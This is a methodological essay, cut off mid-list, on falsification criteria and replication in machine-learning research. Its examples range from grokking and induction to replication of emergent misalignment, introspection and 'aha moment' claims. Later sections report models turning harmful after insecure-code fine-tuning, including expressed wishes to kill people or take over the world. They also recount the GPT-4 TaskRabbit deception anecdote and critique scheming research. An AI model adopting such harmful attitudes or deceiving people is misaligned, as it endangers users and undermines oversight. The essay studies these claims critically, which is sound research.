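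Such a test also needs a control that isolates the proposed cause. Some researchers have proposed that pressure towards low-rank weights, which use fewer independent directions, causes grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix as the product of two smaller ones, which caps its rank. With a cap of 64, their MLPs grokked after about 2,450 steps, compared with 12,483 for ordinary MLPs. But writing the matrix as a product without any cap reduced the time further, to 1,667 steps, so the cap itself had slowed grokking. A criterion that compared the capped network only with the ordinary one would have wrongly confirmed the low-rank explanation.

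## Writing a kill criterion and living with the result

The comparison between rank-capped and ordinary networks would have supported a wrong explanation of grokking even if somebody had registered it years ahead. Registering a criterion early doesn't help if the criterion is poor. A good criterion specifies the exact claim, the quantity to measure, the threshold, the runs that count, the faults that would void the test, and what the researchers will concede if the claim fails the test. For claims about emergence, it should also include negative runs, which are training runs designed so that the phenomenon cannot occur.

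### What goes into a criterion

The wording of a claim determines which results can refute it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examined whether models invent more sources after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw language model into an assistant. On obscure but real material, the estimated share of answers with invented citations rose from 8% to 45%. A registered claim that "post-training increases fabrication" would have passed easily. But the study had registered a more specific claim, that the rate would climb more steeply for obscure material than for well-known material. The paper reports this headline prediction as unsupported because the rate did not climb more steeply for obscure material.

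The measured quantity has to capture what the researchers care about. Howe planned to compare two early warnings of induction, one based on the precursor component and one on the training loss, by how well each ranked the runs from earliest to latest. Both had a rank correlation of 0.977. But the precursor warning typically came 975 steps before the ability, compared with 50 for the loss warning, so the registered measure missed the important difference, which was how early each warning came.

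The definition should also specify technical settings. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of what models lose during preference training, predicted that a certain margin would be larger for style than for tools at every checkpoint, but its plan did not specify the numerical precision. The prediction held at none of the four checkpoints in one number format and at two of the four in another. It failed in both formats, but if it had required only at least half the checkpoints, it would have failed in the first and passed in the second.

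An ambiguous threshold causes similar trouble. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of published claims, registered a margin of 2 percentage points and a clause about using a claim's own margin if it stated one. The team's reading of that clause raised the number of claims below its planning threshold from 1 of 12 to 5. A later ruling reduced this to 4, which remained the published figure for ten days. The team then recognised that no source stated a margin and returned to the plain reading, under which 1 of 11 claims falls short.

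Results close to the threshold need their own rule. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) follows one claim in a community of AI agents until the claim's own author ended it. The kill criterion compared a single estimate with a threshold and did not account for uncertainty, though intervals calculated afterwards happened to support the same verdict. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* handled this better in one of its comparisons, where it set boundaries at plus and minus 5 percentage points and committed to calling a result ambiguous if the estimate was within 2 points of a boundary and its confidence interval crossed that boundary.

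A criterion should specify the number of runs, when data collection stops, and whether anyone may repeat a disappointing run. *Specification Before Generation* (2026), which tested a way of instructing code-writing models, prohibited regenerating any output for any reason once the experiment had begun.

A control can fail to rule out the explanation it was designed to test. In another experiment on fake citations, a simple automated judge preferred the post-trained model's answer in 86% of pairs. To check that the judge wasn't just counting citations, the researchers compared only answers whose citation counts differed by at most one, and the figure fell to 79%. But models averaged 0.09 citations per answer before post-training and 1.31 after it, so the control still allowed the most common contrast, no citation against one. The researchers discovered this by inspecting the control afterward,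 though a few pilot answers would have revealed it.

Finally, researchers have to say what they will give up if the criterion is met. *The norm, not the labels* (2026), a study of neural networks that approximate engineering stress calculations, defines its kill conditions as results that require withdrawing a claim or abandoning a component. Its first three-dimensional run met three of them. The paper records the verdict as "NO-GO" and reports that one training objective was found to be defective.

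### A vague claim, rewritten

Suppose a team has noticed that "four-digit addition emerges at around 100 million parameters" in its language models and wants to test this on new runs. A complete criterion might look like this:

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | In models of our design, trained on our data for 10 billion tokens, the share of runs that learn four-digit addition jumps between 50 and 100 million parameters. |
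| Quantity | A run has learned addition if it gets at least half of 3,000 unseen sums exactly right. We also record the average loss on the digits of the correct answers. |
| Threshold for the jump | At most 4 of 20 runs succeed at 50 million parameters, and at least 16 of 20 succeed at 100 million. |
| Threshold for sharpness | We fit a power law to the digit loss of models with 10 to 50 million parameters. At 100 million, the average loss is below the fitted curve by more than twice the standard deviation between pilot runs. |
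| Runs that count | Seeds 1–20 at each size, with seeds 21–25 in reserve. We add no others. |
| Validity gate | Before anyone sees the addition scores, we replace any run whose general training loss is more than 5% above the median for its size. If the reserves run out, the test is unscoreable. |
| Negative runs | We train ten models with 100 million parameters on the same data with the answers to all sums scrambled. If any of them passes as having learned addition, the test is unscoreable. |
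| Consequence | If the jump threshold fails, we withdraw the claim. If only the sharpness threshold fails, we say that exact-match accuracy rises late and stop using the word "emerges". |

The team calculated the numbers for the jump. If the true success rates were 10% and 90%, the team would meet the threshold about 92% of the time, compared with about 0.3% if the rate rose gently from 40% to 60%. The sharpness threshold guards against a jump that comes only from exact-match scoring. The validity gate depends only on the general loss, so nobody can discard a run because they dislike its addition score.

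### A rule that small models learn and then lose

*Natural Ungrokking*, by Juliana Li and Diya Sreedhar, applied criteria of this kind to a whole project. They trained language models with 11.5 million parameters for 4,400 steps each. After "Sue cried because", a model should continue with "she", even though "he" is more common overall. One model trained on web text got 94% of such prompts right by step 925 and almost none by step 3,500. It still got prompts like "Tom cried because" right, so it had kept the construction and lost only the rule for matching the pronoun to the name. The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that contains far more evidence for it.

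To see what was happening inside the models, the researchers tracked a margin:

margin = average of [ln p(she) − ln p(he)] over prompts with a female cue

A positive margin means the rule is ahead. They registered 42 predictions and gave seven groups of them a hard falsifier, a result that would count against the group's central claim.

| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable | Hard falsifier |
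|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on the amount of data | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Which rules survive on which text | 4 | 0 | 0 | Did not fire |
| Public models from other developers | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| Theory of a critical frequency | 0 | 2 | 0 | Did not fire |
| The margin and other internal measures | 3 | 1 | 2 | Fired |
| Restoring the rule | 3 | 3 | 2 | Fired |
| Destroying the rule | 3 | 0 | 2 | Did not fire |
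| Timing of the restoration | 1 | 1 | 2 | Did not fire |
| Destroying a second rule | 3 | 2 | 0 | None |
| New test sentences | 3 | 0 | 0 | Did not fire |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 | 2 of 7 fired |

One run triggered the falsifier for the margin. The prediction covered every model and assumed that all the models trained on web text would end below 50% accuracy on the conflicting prompts, but one ended at 77%. This refuted the universal claim but left the link between margin and behaviour largely intact. In all 18 runs of the main experiment, the final margin was positive exactly when accuracy was above 50%. A separate prediction about timing passed, as the margin crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse in behaviour in both web runs where it was usable.

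Li and Sreedhar's other falsifier produced a more damaging result. When they changed every "she" to "he" after girls' names in the stories, the rule disappeared in all three runs. They expected the reverse to work as well, so they added sentences supporting the rule to the web text, at up to three times the density found in TinyStories. The prediction would be falsified if fewer than two of three runs recovered the rule at both the full and the triple dose. No run recovered it at any dose, so the prediction failed.

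So the frequency of the evidence did not control the rule in both directions. The asymmetry between destroying and restoring remained after this prediction failed. It was an exploratory finding at that stage, and it now appears in the paper's subtitle.

About a third of the added sentences had arrived after the rule had already collapsed, which was an obvious excuse for the earlier result. The researchers registered a new test in which all the sentences arrived by step 2,400. Again, no run recovered. One model reached 100% accuracy while the sentences were arriving but lost the rule once they stopped. The asymmetry therefore held in a test that could have overturned it, though only for one rule and three seeds.

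The main finding, that rules with more support in the training text tend to survive, also held up. So did the result of the destruction experiment when they repeated it with the choice between "a" and "an". As they flipped more of the evidence, average accuracy fell from 96% to 67%, 49%, 29%, 13% and finally zero. They had predicted that the rule would still survive the first dose of flipped evidence, and they counted that prediction as a failure.

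One weakness is that the main measure of the pronoun rule used only 12 questions, so each was worth about 8 percentage points. The run that ended at 77% missed the 80% threshold for survival by less than the value of one question.

### A language designed to break the forecast

A method for forecasting abilities can look excellent if nobody checks how often it predicts abilities that never appear. Howe therefore trained 33 negative runs alongside the ordinary ones. In the first set, ten models learned from text without repeated sequences, so their training did not reward induction. Another five had only one layer, too few for induction to form.

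The forecasting rule raised an alarm when the precursor, the component that attends to the preceding word, crossed a threshold. It raised no alarm in any of these 15 runs. Howe had expected the precursor to form even in the ten models without repetition, and so counted its absence as a wrong prediction. In the artificial language used for these runs, the current word alone determined the odds of the next one. Looking one word further back was useful only for spotting repeats, so without repeats the precursor never formed. These negative runs were too easy a test to show what would happen if the precursor were useful for something else.

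Howe then designed a language in which the precursor also helped with ordinary prediction, because the odds of the next word depended partly on the word before the current one. The alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn induction, between steps 650 and 4,400, so the precursor was a sign of induction only in languages where it had no other use.

The registration for this test included an alternative rule, which raised an alarm only if the precursor and an early improvement in copying appeared at the same checkpoint. This combined rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. It put the ten runs that learned induction in exactly the right order, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. Howe had fixed the rule before the runs existed, so it was a successful competing prediction rather than a patch made to fit the failure.

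Howe calls the false-alarm rate "certified", which is too strong. If ten negative runs produce no alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 26% by the 95% bound used earlier. With all 33 runs, the bound is about 9%, which is above the 5% limit Howe set for choosing forecasting rules. Bringing it below 5% would take 59 negative runs with no alarms. Most of the 33 runs also came from the easier language.

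The thresholds for success deserve the same scrutiny. In the blind tests described earlier, the threshold was 7 correct intervals out of 10. A rule whose intervals were right only half the time would have a 17% chance of passing, and one that was right 70% of the time would have a 65% chance, so the threshold would usually reject a bad rule but often pass a mediocre one. The results of 10 and 9 out of 10 are more convincing than a bare pass, especially since each interval was only 300 steps wide and the ability had appeared over a range of 1,750 steps in the calibration runs.

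Four kill criteria fired during the project as a whole, three of them in an earlier part on grokking.

| Idea being tested | What went wrong | What Howe did |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm can forecast grokking in arithmetic with at most 5% false alarms | Blocked runs showed more apparent progress than runs that later succeeded | Reported that no forecaster qualified |
| Thresholds fitted on one kind of task work on another | They failed in both directions | Relied on knowledge of the mechanism instead |
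| An internal signal that needs no labelled data gives early warning | It raised false alarms on new negative runs, and mostly detected the experimenter's interventions | Gave up the signal |
| A single outside factor fixes the gap between precursor and induction | Halving the learning rate and halving the batch size each more than doubled the gap | Replaced the fixed gap with a proportional one |

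The third signal had seemed the most impressive, with a validated warning of 34,200 steps. Only new runs and new negatives exposed it.

Howe based the proportional rule on a pattern noticed afterwards in 80 runs, where induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. Howe then fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it on five runs with a new learning rate. Induction fell inside it in all five. The new rule covers more situations than the old one but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it forecasts induction between steps 6,105 and 7,480, an interval more than four times as wide as the old one. It would be useful to know how the old rule scored on the same five runs.

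### When a repaired claim is a new claim

Both studies carried on after their criteria fired. Does that mean the original claims were refuted, or only improved?

The results refuted the claims as registered. The gap is not fixed across learning rates, and adding evidence did not bring the pronoun rule back. Finding a better version of a claim later does not undo this. The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to think about the separate question of whether the broader idea deserves more work.

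Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, argued that we should judge series of theories rather than single theories. Popper had asked only that a repaired theory make new predictions that could fail. Lakatos called a repair progressive if the new version predicts something unexpected and at least some of its new predictions come true. Otherwise, the series is degenerating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* illustrates progress with Halley's comet, which returned when and where Newton's theory implied it would. Lakatos's example of a degenerating series was Marxism, whose defenders, in his view, explained each failed prediction after the event and predicted nothing new that came true.

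Howe's proportional rule counts as progressive, though it loses some precision. The excuse about timing in *Natural Ungrokking* led to a new prediction that turned out to be false, and the researchers reported that too. Their critical-frequency theory also failed both of its predictions, partly because the registered counting method missed girls' names in the web text. A simpler count of word pairs fits the results, but the researchers chose it after seeing those results, so its value as a repair is unknown until it is tested on the replication runs they set aside.

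A more modest case from 2026 shows a partly successful repair. A researcher working with small transformers proposed that a network retains information internally only if it needs that information to predict the next token. The researcher registered the prediction that a model trained on paths through mazes would not retain the starting cell. A probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal state, recovered the cell 15 percentage points more often than in an untrained network. This exceeded the preset limit of 10 points, so the prediction failed.

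The researcher then suggested that attention also carries some input forward whether or not it is useful, and registered two predictions about web-server logs. The model retained the size of the first request, as this narrow addition predicted. It also retained a running count of large responses, which the general theory predicted it would not. After this further failure, the researcher gave up the general theory and put the chance that the remaining claim would survive the next serious test at about 40%.

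Saying that the maze model was too small, without naming a size at which the prediction should come true, would have been a purely protective repair. Continuing to call tasks "emergent" after the 2022 loss check came close to this, because it changed the word's meaning without adding a new prediction.

Lakatos's view also implies an objection to kill criteria, because he held that no experiment alone can falsify a theory and that falsification has to wait for a better theory. An example from astronomy supports his caution. If the earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody detected this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory. An astronomer who had promised in 1600 to give up the theory if no shift was visible would have abandoned a correct idea.

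But the objection applies mainly to criteria that put a whole theory at risk in one test. A kill criterion for an emergence claim usually covers one prediction under stated conditions, and researchers can abandon that prediction and keep working on the idea. A validity gate would also have helped the astronomer, because failing to observe a shift is unscoreable if the instruments cannot detect one of the expected size.

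Lakatos also counted already known facts as predictions, which a registration would not allow. This is risky in machine learning, because someone who already has 80 runs can usually find a formula that fits them. A repaired claim should therefore start again with no confirmations. By this standard, only five of the 85 runs count as support for Howe's proportional rule.

*Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) applied such a rule to 25 modules of an AI agent system to test whether each did what its name implied. Some modules worked well after the auditor repaired them, and one repair cut errors by 52%. But the criteria covered the system as released, so these successes did not count as confirmations.

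The psychologist Paul Meehl, in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), thought that defending a theory by amendment is reasonable only if the theory already has "money in the bank", meaning that it has correctly predicted things that would be a strange coincidence if it were false. Howe's forecasts had some support of this kind when the fixed gap broke, since they had passed two blind tests. The theory about what networks retain had much less, because its earlier successes came from results that the researcher had interpreted afterwards or that other people had already found.

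### Criteria that cannot hurt

Authors can follow every rule so far and still take little risk, most simply by setting a threshold that almost nothing could cross. The critical-frequency theory in *Natural Ungrokking* failed both its predictions without triggering its hard falsifier. The falsifier required that, in some group of runs, the two rules with the least support survive while the two with the most support collapse. This is the complete reverse of what the theory predicts, so a theory with no predictive value would not have triggered it. Some groups had only three rules with valid scores. If the falsifier was limited to those three, it could not have been triggered there, because the middle rule would have had to both survive and collapse.

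A validity gate can have the same effect. In the test of timing, the falsifier depended partly on the margin, which was usable in only one of the three runs with early sentences. The falsifier did not fire because it could not be scored, and the paper says so in the caption to its ledger. "Did not fire" in a summary table can therefore mean that a claim survived or that nobody could test it. It would be clearer to report each falsifier as fired, tested but not fired, or untested.

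But the gates also voided results that favored the researchers. At the middle dose of the destruction experiment, the edited text damaged two unrelated rules in two of the three runs, so the gate voided both predictions for that dose, though both would otherwise have passed. The gates were credible because the researchers had fixed them beforehand and applied them even when this removed a success. They would be stronger with a limit on how many predictions can be unscoreable before the researchers have to drop the claim or rerun the experiment.

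Registering many predictions also lets authors put the successes in the abstract and the failures in an appendix. A count such as "22 passed" means little on its own. One of the 22 was that a hundredth of the full dose would not restore the rule, which is much less risky than predicting that the full dose would. Adding falsifiers also makes a false alarm more likely. If seven true claims each had an independent 10% chance of triggering their falsifier by accident, at least one falsifier would be triggered 52% of the time. Authors should therefore say beforehand which predictions matter most and which claims each falsifier would refute.

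Some studies have tried to limit selective emphasis. *Specification Before Generation* paired its three hypotheses with three refuters and committed to reporting the refuters' results first. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* lists what happened to every secondary measure in its plan, including two that the software never recorded. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), which studies how to detect errors in the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on, did not allow predictions to be revised in light of new data, only refuted. Three of its five predictions about how the error grows with problem size failed, and the detector did not meet a threshold that had been in the project's description since before any code was written.

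Researchers who commit to not rewriting their predictions should still be able to change their analysis. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* points out that a deviation can make a test more severe as well as less. The researchers studying fake citations, for example, had planned an additional analysis only if a certain warning sign appeared in the pooled data. It didn't, but they saw the same sign in the legal questions and ran the analysis anyway. They had recorded this decision before fitting the main model, so readers can tell that they didn't make it to rescue a result. The additional analysis didn't change their conclusion.

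Both main examples here come from small models, and the authors kept both registrations in their own public code repositories. Li and Sreedhar's training runs took about 36 hours of processor time in total, and Howe used a single consumer graphics card. It is fairly easy to give up a claim when another experiment takes so little computing. *How a Prediction Dies* suggests that authors will end their own claims less often as they have more at stake, and proposes measuring this by comparing how often it happens when stakes are small and when they are large, but it has only one case to report so far.

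## Replication thresholds when a large model cannot be retrained

Howe could retrain a two-layer network dozens of times on one graphics card, but hardly anyone can retrain a commercial language model from scratch to see whether a result recurs. Many of the best-known claims about AI behaviour concern a single finished model. Requiring ten training seeds is pointless in such cases, but researchers can repeat almost every other part of the study.

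### Five things to repeat

| What changes | What the researchers do | Error this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Put the same question to the same model again | A striking answer that the model rarely gives |
| Prompts | Use new questions, examples or wording | A result that depends on one wording or on hand-picked questions |
| Fine-tuning | Repeat the additional training with new seeds or settings | One lucky run, or an effect of one training recipe |
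| Model family | Test models from other developers | A quirk of one model's data or design |
| Laboratory | Let another team run the test with its own code and controls | Programming errors, selective reporting, unnoticed help from the researchers |

Language models choose their words partly at random, so even the first row matters. In an example from *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 switches between options A and B on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. The researchers chose this example for its high variance, so it isn't typical. Still, someone who asked only once could have reported either answer as the model's attitude to being switched off.

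A thousand samples from one prompt give no information about other prompts. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) examines whether harmful examples in a prompt lead a model to misbehave on unrelated questions. The first experiments had reused a single set of eight examples, so the team drew ten new, non-overlapping sets in each of two domains and asked 64 questions with every set. About a third of the scored replies were misaligned when the examples appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, compared with about 1% when the same text appeared as documents. For the financial examples, the estimated difference was 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 20 to 41. The interval is wide because it allows for chance in both the questions and the example sets, and readers need to account for both before expecting the effect with a new set.

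Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Repeating it takes much less computing power than repeating the original training, but every repetition starts from the same model and inherits its peculiarities.

The last two rows of the table are hard to separate in practice. An outside team that can't access the original model has to use a different one. If the team gets a different result, the cause may be a mistake by the first laboratory or a difference between the two models.

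### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, while a model fine-tuned on secure code did not. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means that nobody had trained for the behaviour rather than that it appeared suddenly with scale.

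The original study's headline rate of 20% came from eight questions picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on the study's 48 preregistered questions. The effect was still present on those questions, but at less than a third of the headline rate.

Schreiber and Goldstein then repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. On the eight chosen questions, 7.5% of the answers were clearly misaligned, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. A second laboratory had therefore found the same phenomenon, though differences in scoring may explain part of the drop from 20%. The gap in average alignment score between the two models was nearly twice as large on the eight questions (11.7 percentage points) as on the 48 (6.5 points). On individual questions, it ranged from 2 points for a complaint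 about a husband to 32 points for "What is your wish?"

The result was less consistent in other model families. The two researchers fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, using two seeds for nearly all of them. They scored 720 sentence completions per model from 0 to 10. The table shows how much worse the version trained on insecure code scored in the five models with at least one significant result. Asterisks mark the significant results.

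| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The paper counts only the first two as consistent and concludes that the phenomenon is "far from universal". That fairly describes the whole set, since most of the other seven models showed little or no effect, but it understates the evidence from the three in the middle. All three got worse with both seeds, and Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance on the first seed (p = 0.051). Two seeds is also a very small sample, since an effect that occurs in half of all runs would appear in both only a quarter of the time.

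Consistent misalignment appeared only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which suggests a size threshold. But the correlation between size and severity (0.67) is based on 13 models and depends heavily on the largest few, which come from only a few developers. The threshold also did not hold when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became significantly misaligned, although the correlation with size was even stronger (0.90). They warn that misalignment after medical training is weaker evidence of unexpected spread, because bad medical advice is close to what their questions about safety and harm measure. On a separate test of truthfulness, 7 of the 12 got worse.

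Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, give another reason why results differ between data sets. They changed the format of harmful training examples but kept the content, for instance by turning a medical question and its bad answer into a programming exercise. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when the data was code instead of advice. Someone who tests only insecure code may therefore attribute low misalignment to the model's resistance when the format of the data is partly responsible.

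They also challenge the idea that the spread of misalignment is unpredictable. For each of 822 prompts, they measured the distance between the original model's internal representations of the prompt and of the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't arbitrary, but it isn't a forecast, because the team averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer that gave the best correlation. The method ranks prompts within a model and doesn't predict which models will be affected. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

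It is still unclear whether better training practice can prevent the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein found that five of the seven affected runs in their coding experiment had an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no statistically significant misalignment. But they chose each checkpoint by searching backwards for the latest one where the difference was not significant, and the test could have missed a real difference. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning and found no strong run that stayed better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The two results could both be right if the models that stop early still have a higher loss.

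### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model trained only to predict text and not to behave as an assistant. As *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes, the rewards depended on whether answers were accurate and in the right format. The answers became longer and better during training, and DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" at which the model began to reconsider what it had written, often with phrases such as "wait".

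This is a full emergence claim because it implies that the behaviour was missing at first and appeared during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested whether it was missing at first by examining base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base and the Qwen2.5 family that other teams had used in their reproductions. It found that base models already showed such self-correction. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) also cites a report of self-reflection at "epoch 0", the start of training.

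Repeating the reinforcement learning could not have exposed this error, because every new run would start with a base model that sometimes corrects itself and end with a model that does too. Ten laboratories could have confirmed the aha moment without noticing that it was there from the start. Testing the claim required measuring self-correction before training, with the same prompts and the same definition.

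Replications on other base models have had mixed results. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied the method to several and found distinct patterns of behaviour, and reports that training fails if the problems are too hard for the base model to explore. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports the phenomenon in a small vision model, but it was hard to reproduce in the instruction-tuned version of that model. *Understanding Aha Moments* describes another replication in which the model learned complex self-correction but never expressed it in the human-sounding tone of DeepSeek's example. That replication would fail a criterion based on counting the word "wait" but pass one based on corrected mistakes.

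A better measure would be the number of answers in which a model abandons a wrong result and reaches the right one. To claim that a base model does this less than 1% of the time, a researcher would need 299 sampled answers without a single case, using the same 95% bound as for training runs. The sample should cover several prompt formats, since a base model may behave differently under each. Nothing above rules out the weaker claim that reinforcement learning makes self-correction more frequent or more successful.

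### Reports of injected thoughts

Emergent misalignment and the aha moment concern behaviour that anyone can observe. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked whether a model can report on its own internal state. Lindsey works at Anthropic and had access to its Claude models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

The experimenter represented a word such as "dust" by recording the model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then added this vector to the model's activations during a different conversation. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning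 the word, and named the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is below 3%. Injecting the same vectors before unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make the model say yes more often. Lindsey cautions that the models usually fail, that the mechanism may be shallow, and that the experiments don't directly show that the model represents its own states. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model's answers suggested awareness of the injection in just 2 of 50 trials.

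Other researchers could not rerun this test because only Anthropic has access to the model's internals. They could copy the procedure, and a follow-up paper, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), prints the full prompt. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) applied the procedure to two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Both models reported injections and gave no false alarms, though they ran only 30 control trials on one and 50 on the other. At its best layer, Llama reported an injection in 31.7% of coherent trials but named the right concept in only 12.9%.

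Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers that named a specific concept, 75% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong answers should have resembled that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it. They suggest that the models name the right concept mainly because the injection also makes them more likely to talk about it.

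Closer controls weakened the result further. At many layers, the models were just as likely to say that another model had received an injection. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. The two researchers still found an effect beyond these controls, but only after restricting the analysis to layers where the controls looked good. They also changed how they interpreted the question about another model after an earlier version of the paper. The remaining effect would be more convincing if it appeared again with a new set of concepts, with the layers and the meaning of each control fixed beforehand.

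Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, noticed that "somebody altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same trials in Lindsey's design. They therefore added a third condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unaltered. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original test, also reported injected thoughts in the new condition. Neither could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart when asked to choose between them. Singh and colleagues conclude that general sensitivity to oddity could explain the reports, but they do not conclude that the models lack introspection.

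This objection applies most to the strong reading of "introspective awareness", as an ability to inspect one's own states. Lindsey defines the term functionally, and he says he has no direct evidence for the part of the definition that requires an internal representation of the state. So the disagreement is partly about what the experiment measured and partly about what to call it.

Smaller models do worse. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 8B the original test could not distinguish introspection from a general shift in answer probabilities, although the model could compare the strengths of two injections. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injections raised the probability of "yes" by up to 39.1% on questions about introspection and by up to 25.8% on factual questions that confused the model. Under some conditions, the probability shifted more on the confusing questions.

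Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the most thorough negative result, based on over 78,000 measurements on eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The main measure was the probability that a model gives a higher detection score to an altered run than to an unaltered one. This probability was 0.5007, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An equivalence test put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. Schreiber and Goldstein's safe checkpoints lacked this kind of bound.

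Ferrara also checked that the test could detect success. A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. In two of the ordinary models, a simple classifier detected changes from the activations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so the activations contained the information but the models didn't report it. The largest model in the study had 15 billion parameters, while the open models that passed Lindsey's original test had 27 billion or more, so Ferrara's conclusion that current open models cannot introspect in this way is too broad.

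A negative result can also depend on which layer researchers alter. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked a 32-billion-parameter base model which sentence it was. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The model was right 37.7% of the time when they altered layer 6, and 89.6% when they altered the first layer at the same relative strength. They chose the second setting after a wide search, so 89.6% is optimistic, but the gap is far too large for the search to explain.

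They also doubt that a high score on this task means much. A simple classifier could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even in a network with random, untrained weights. The trace of an injection is apparently easy to detect, and a model could learn to detect it without being able to report anything else about itself.

### What several laboratories can miss

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare related research on "scheming" with the attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want.

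The ape language studies involved several animals and several laboratories. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught the chimpanzee Washoe 132 signs, and she signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. David Premack's chimpanzee Sarah used tokens, and Francine Patterson reported that the gorilla Koko knew over 1,000 signs. Herbert Terrace began working with the chimpanzee Nim hoping to confirm such results. In his longest sequence, of 16 signs, Nim begged for an orange. After recording and counting every exchange, Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

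Repetition in other laboratories hadn't exposed the problem because they all relied on impressive anecdotes and had no estimate of what random signing would produce. The same thing can happen with language models if every team copies the original prompt. Introspection studies that copied the test mostly confirmed the result, and the doubts came from studies that added a control.

Summerfield and colleagues criticize the scheming literature for leaning on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in terms such as "pretending" that imply human motives. One of their examples is the story that GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a visual puzzle for it. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser, and the prompts are not public. They also praise some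 work, including the emergent misalignment paper, for carefully testing how far the behaviour generalized.

They expect several objections, including that anecdotes are enough when the worst case is catastrophic. They reply that without knowing how often a behaviour recurs, nobody can tell a tendency from an accident. This seems right for estimates of risk, but a single well-documented case refutes the claim that a model never does something. Another objection is that AI systems improve every few months and apes don't. They concede this and accept that releasing rough findings early is sometimes justified. The comparison with ape research is also unfair to AI research in one respect, since nobody could show the chimpanzee Washoe the same swan a thousand times, whereas researchers can easily repeat a test on a language model.

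### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

New models arrive so often that researchers can use them as unseen data. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose this for studies that use language models to label data. Such studies are prone to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection, because a researcher can secretly try a hundred prompts on an available model before registering the best one. The protocol works as follows:

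1. Develop the analysis on current models, changing prompts and settings as often as necessary.
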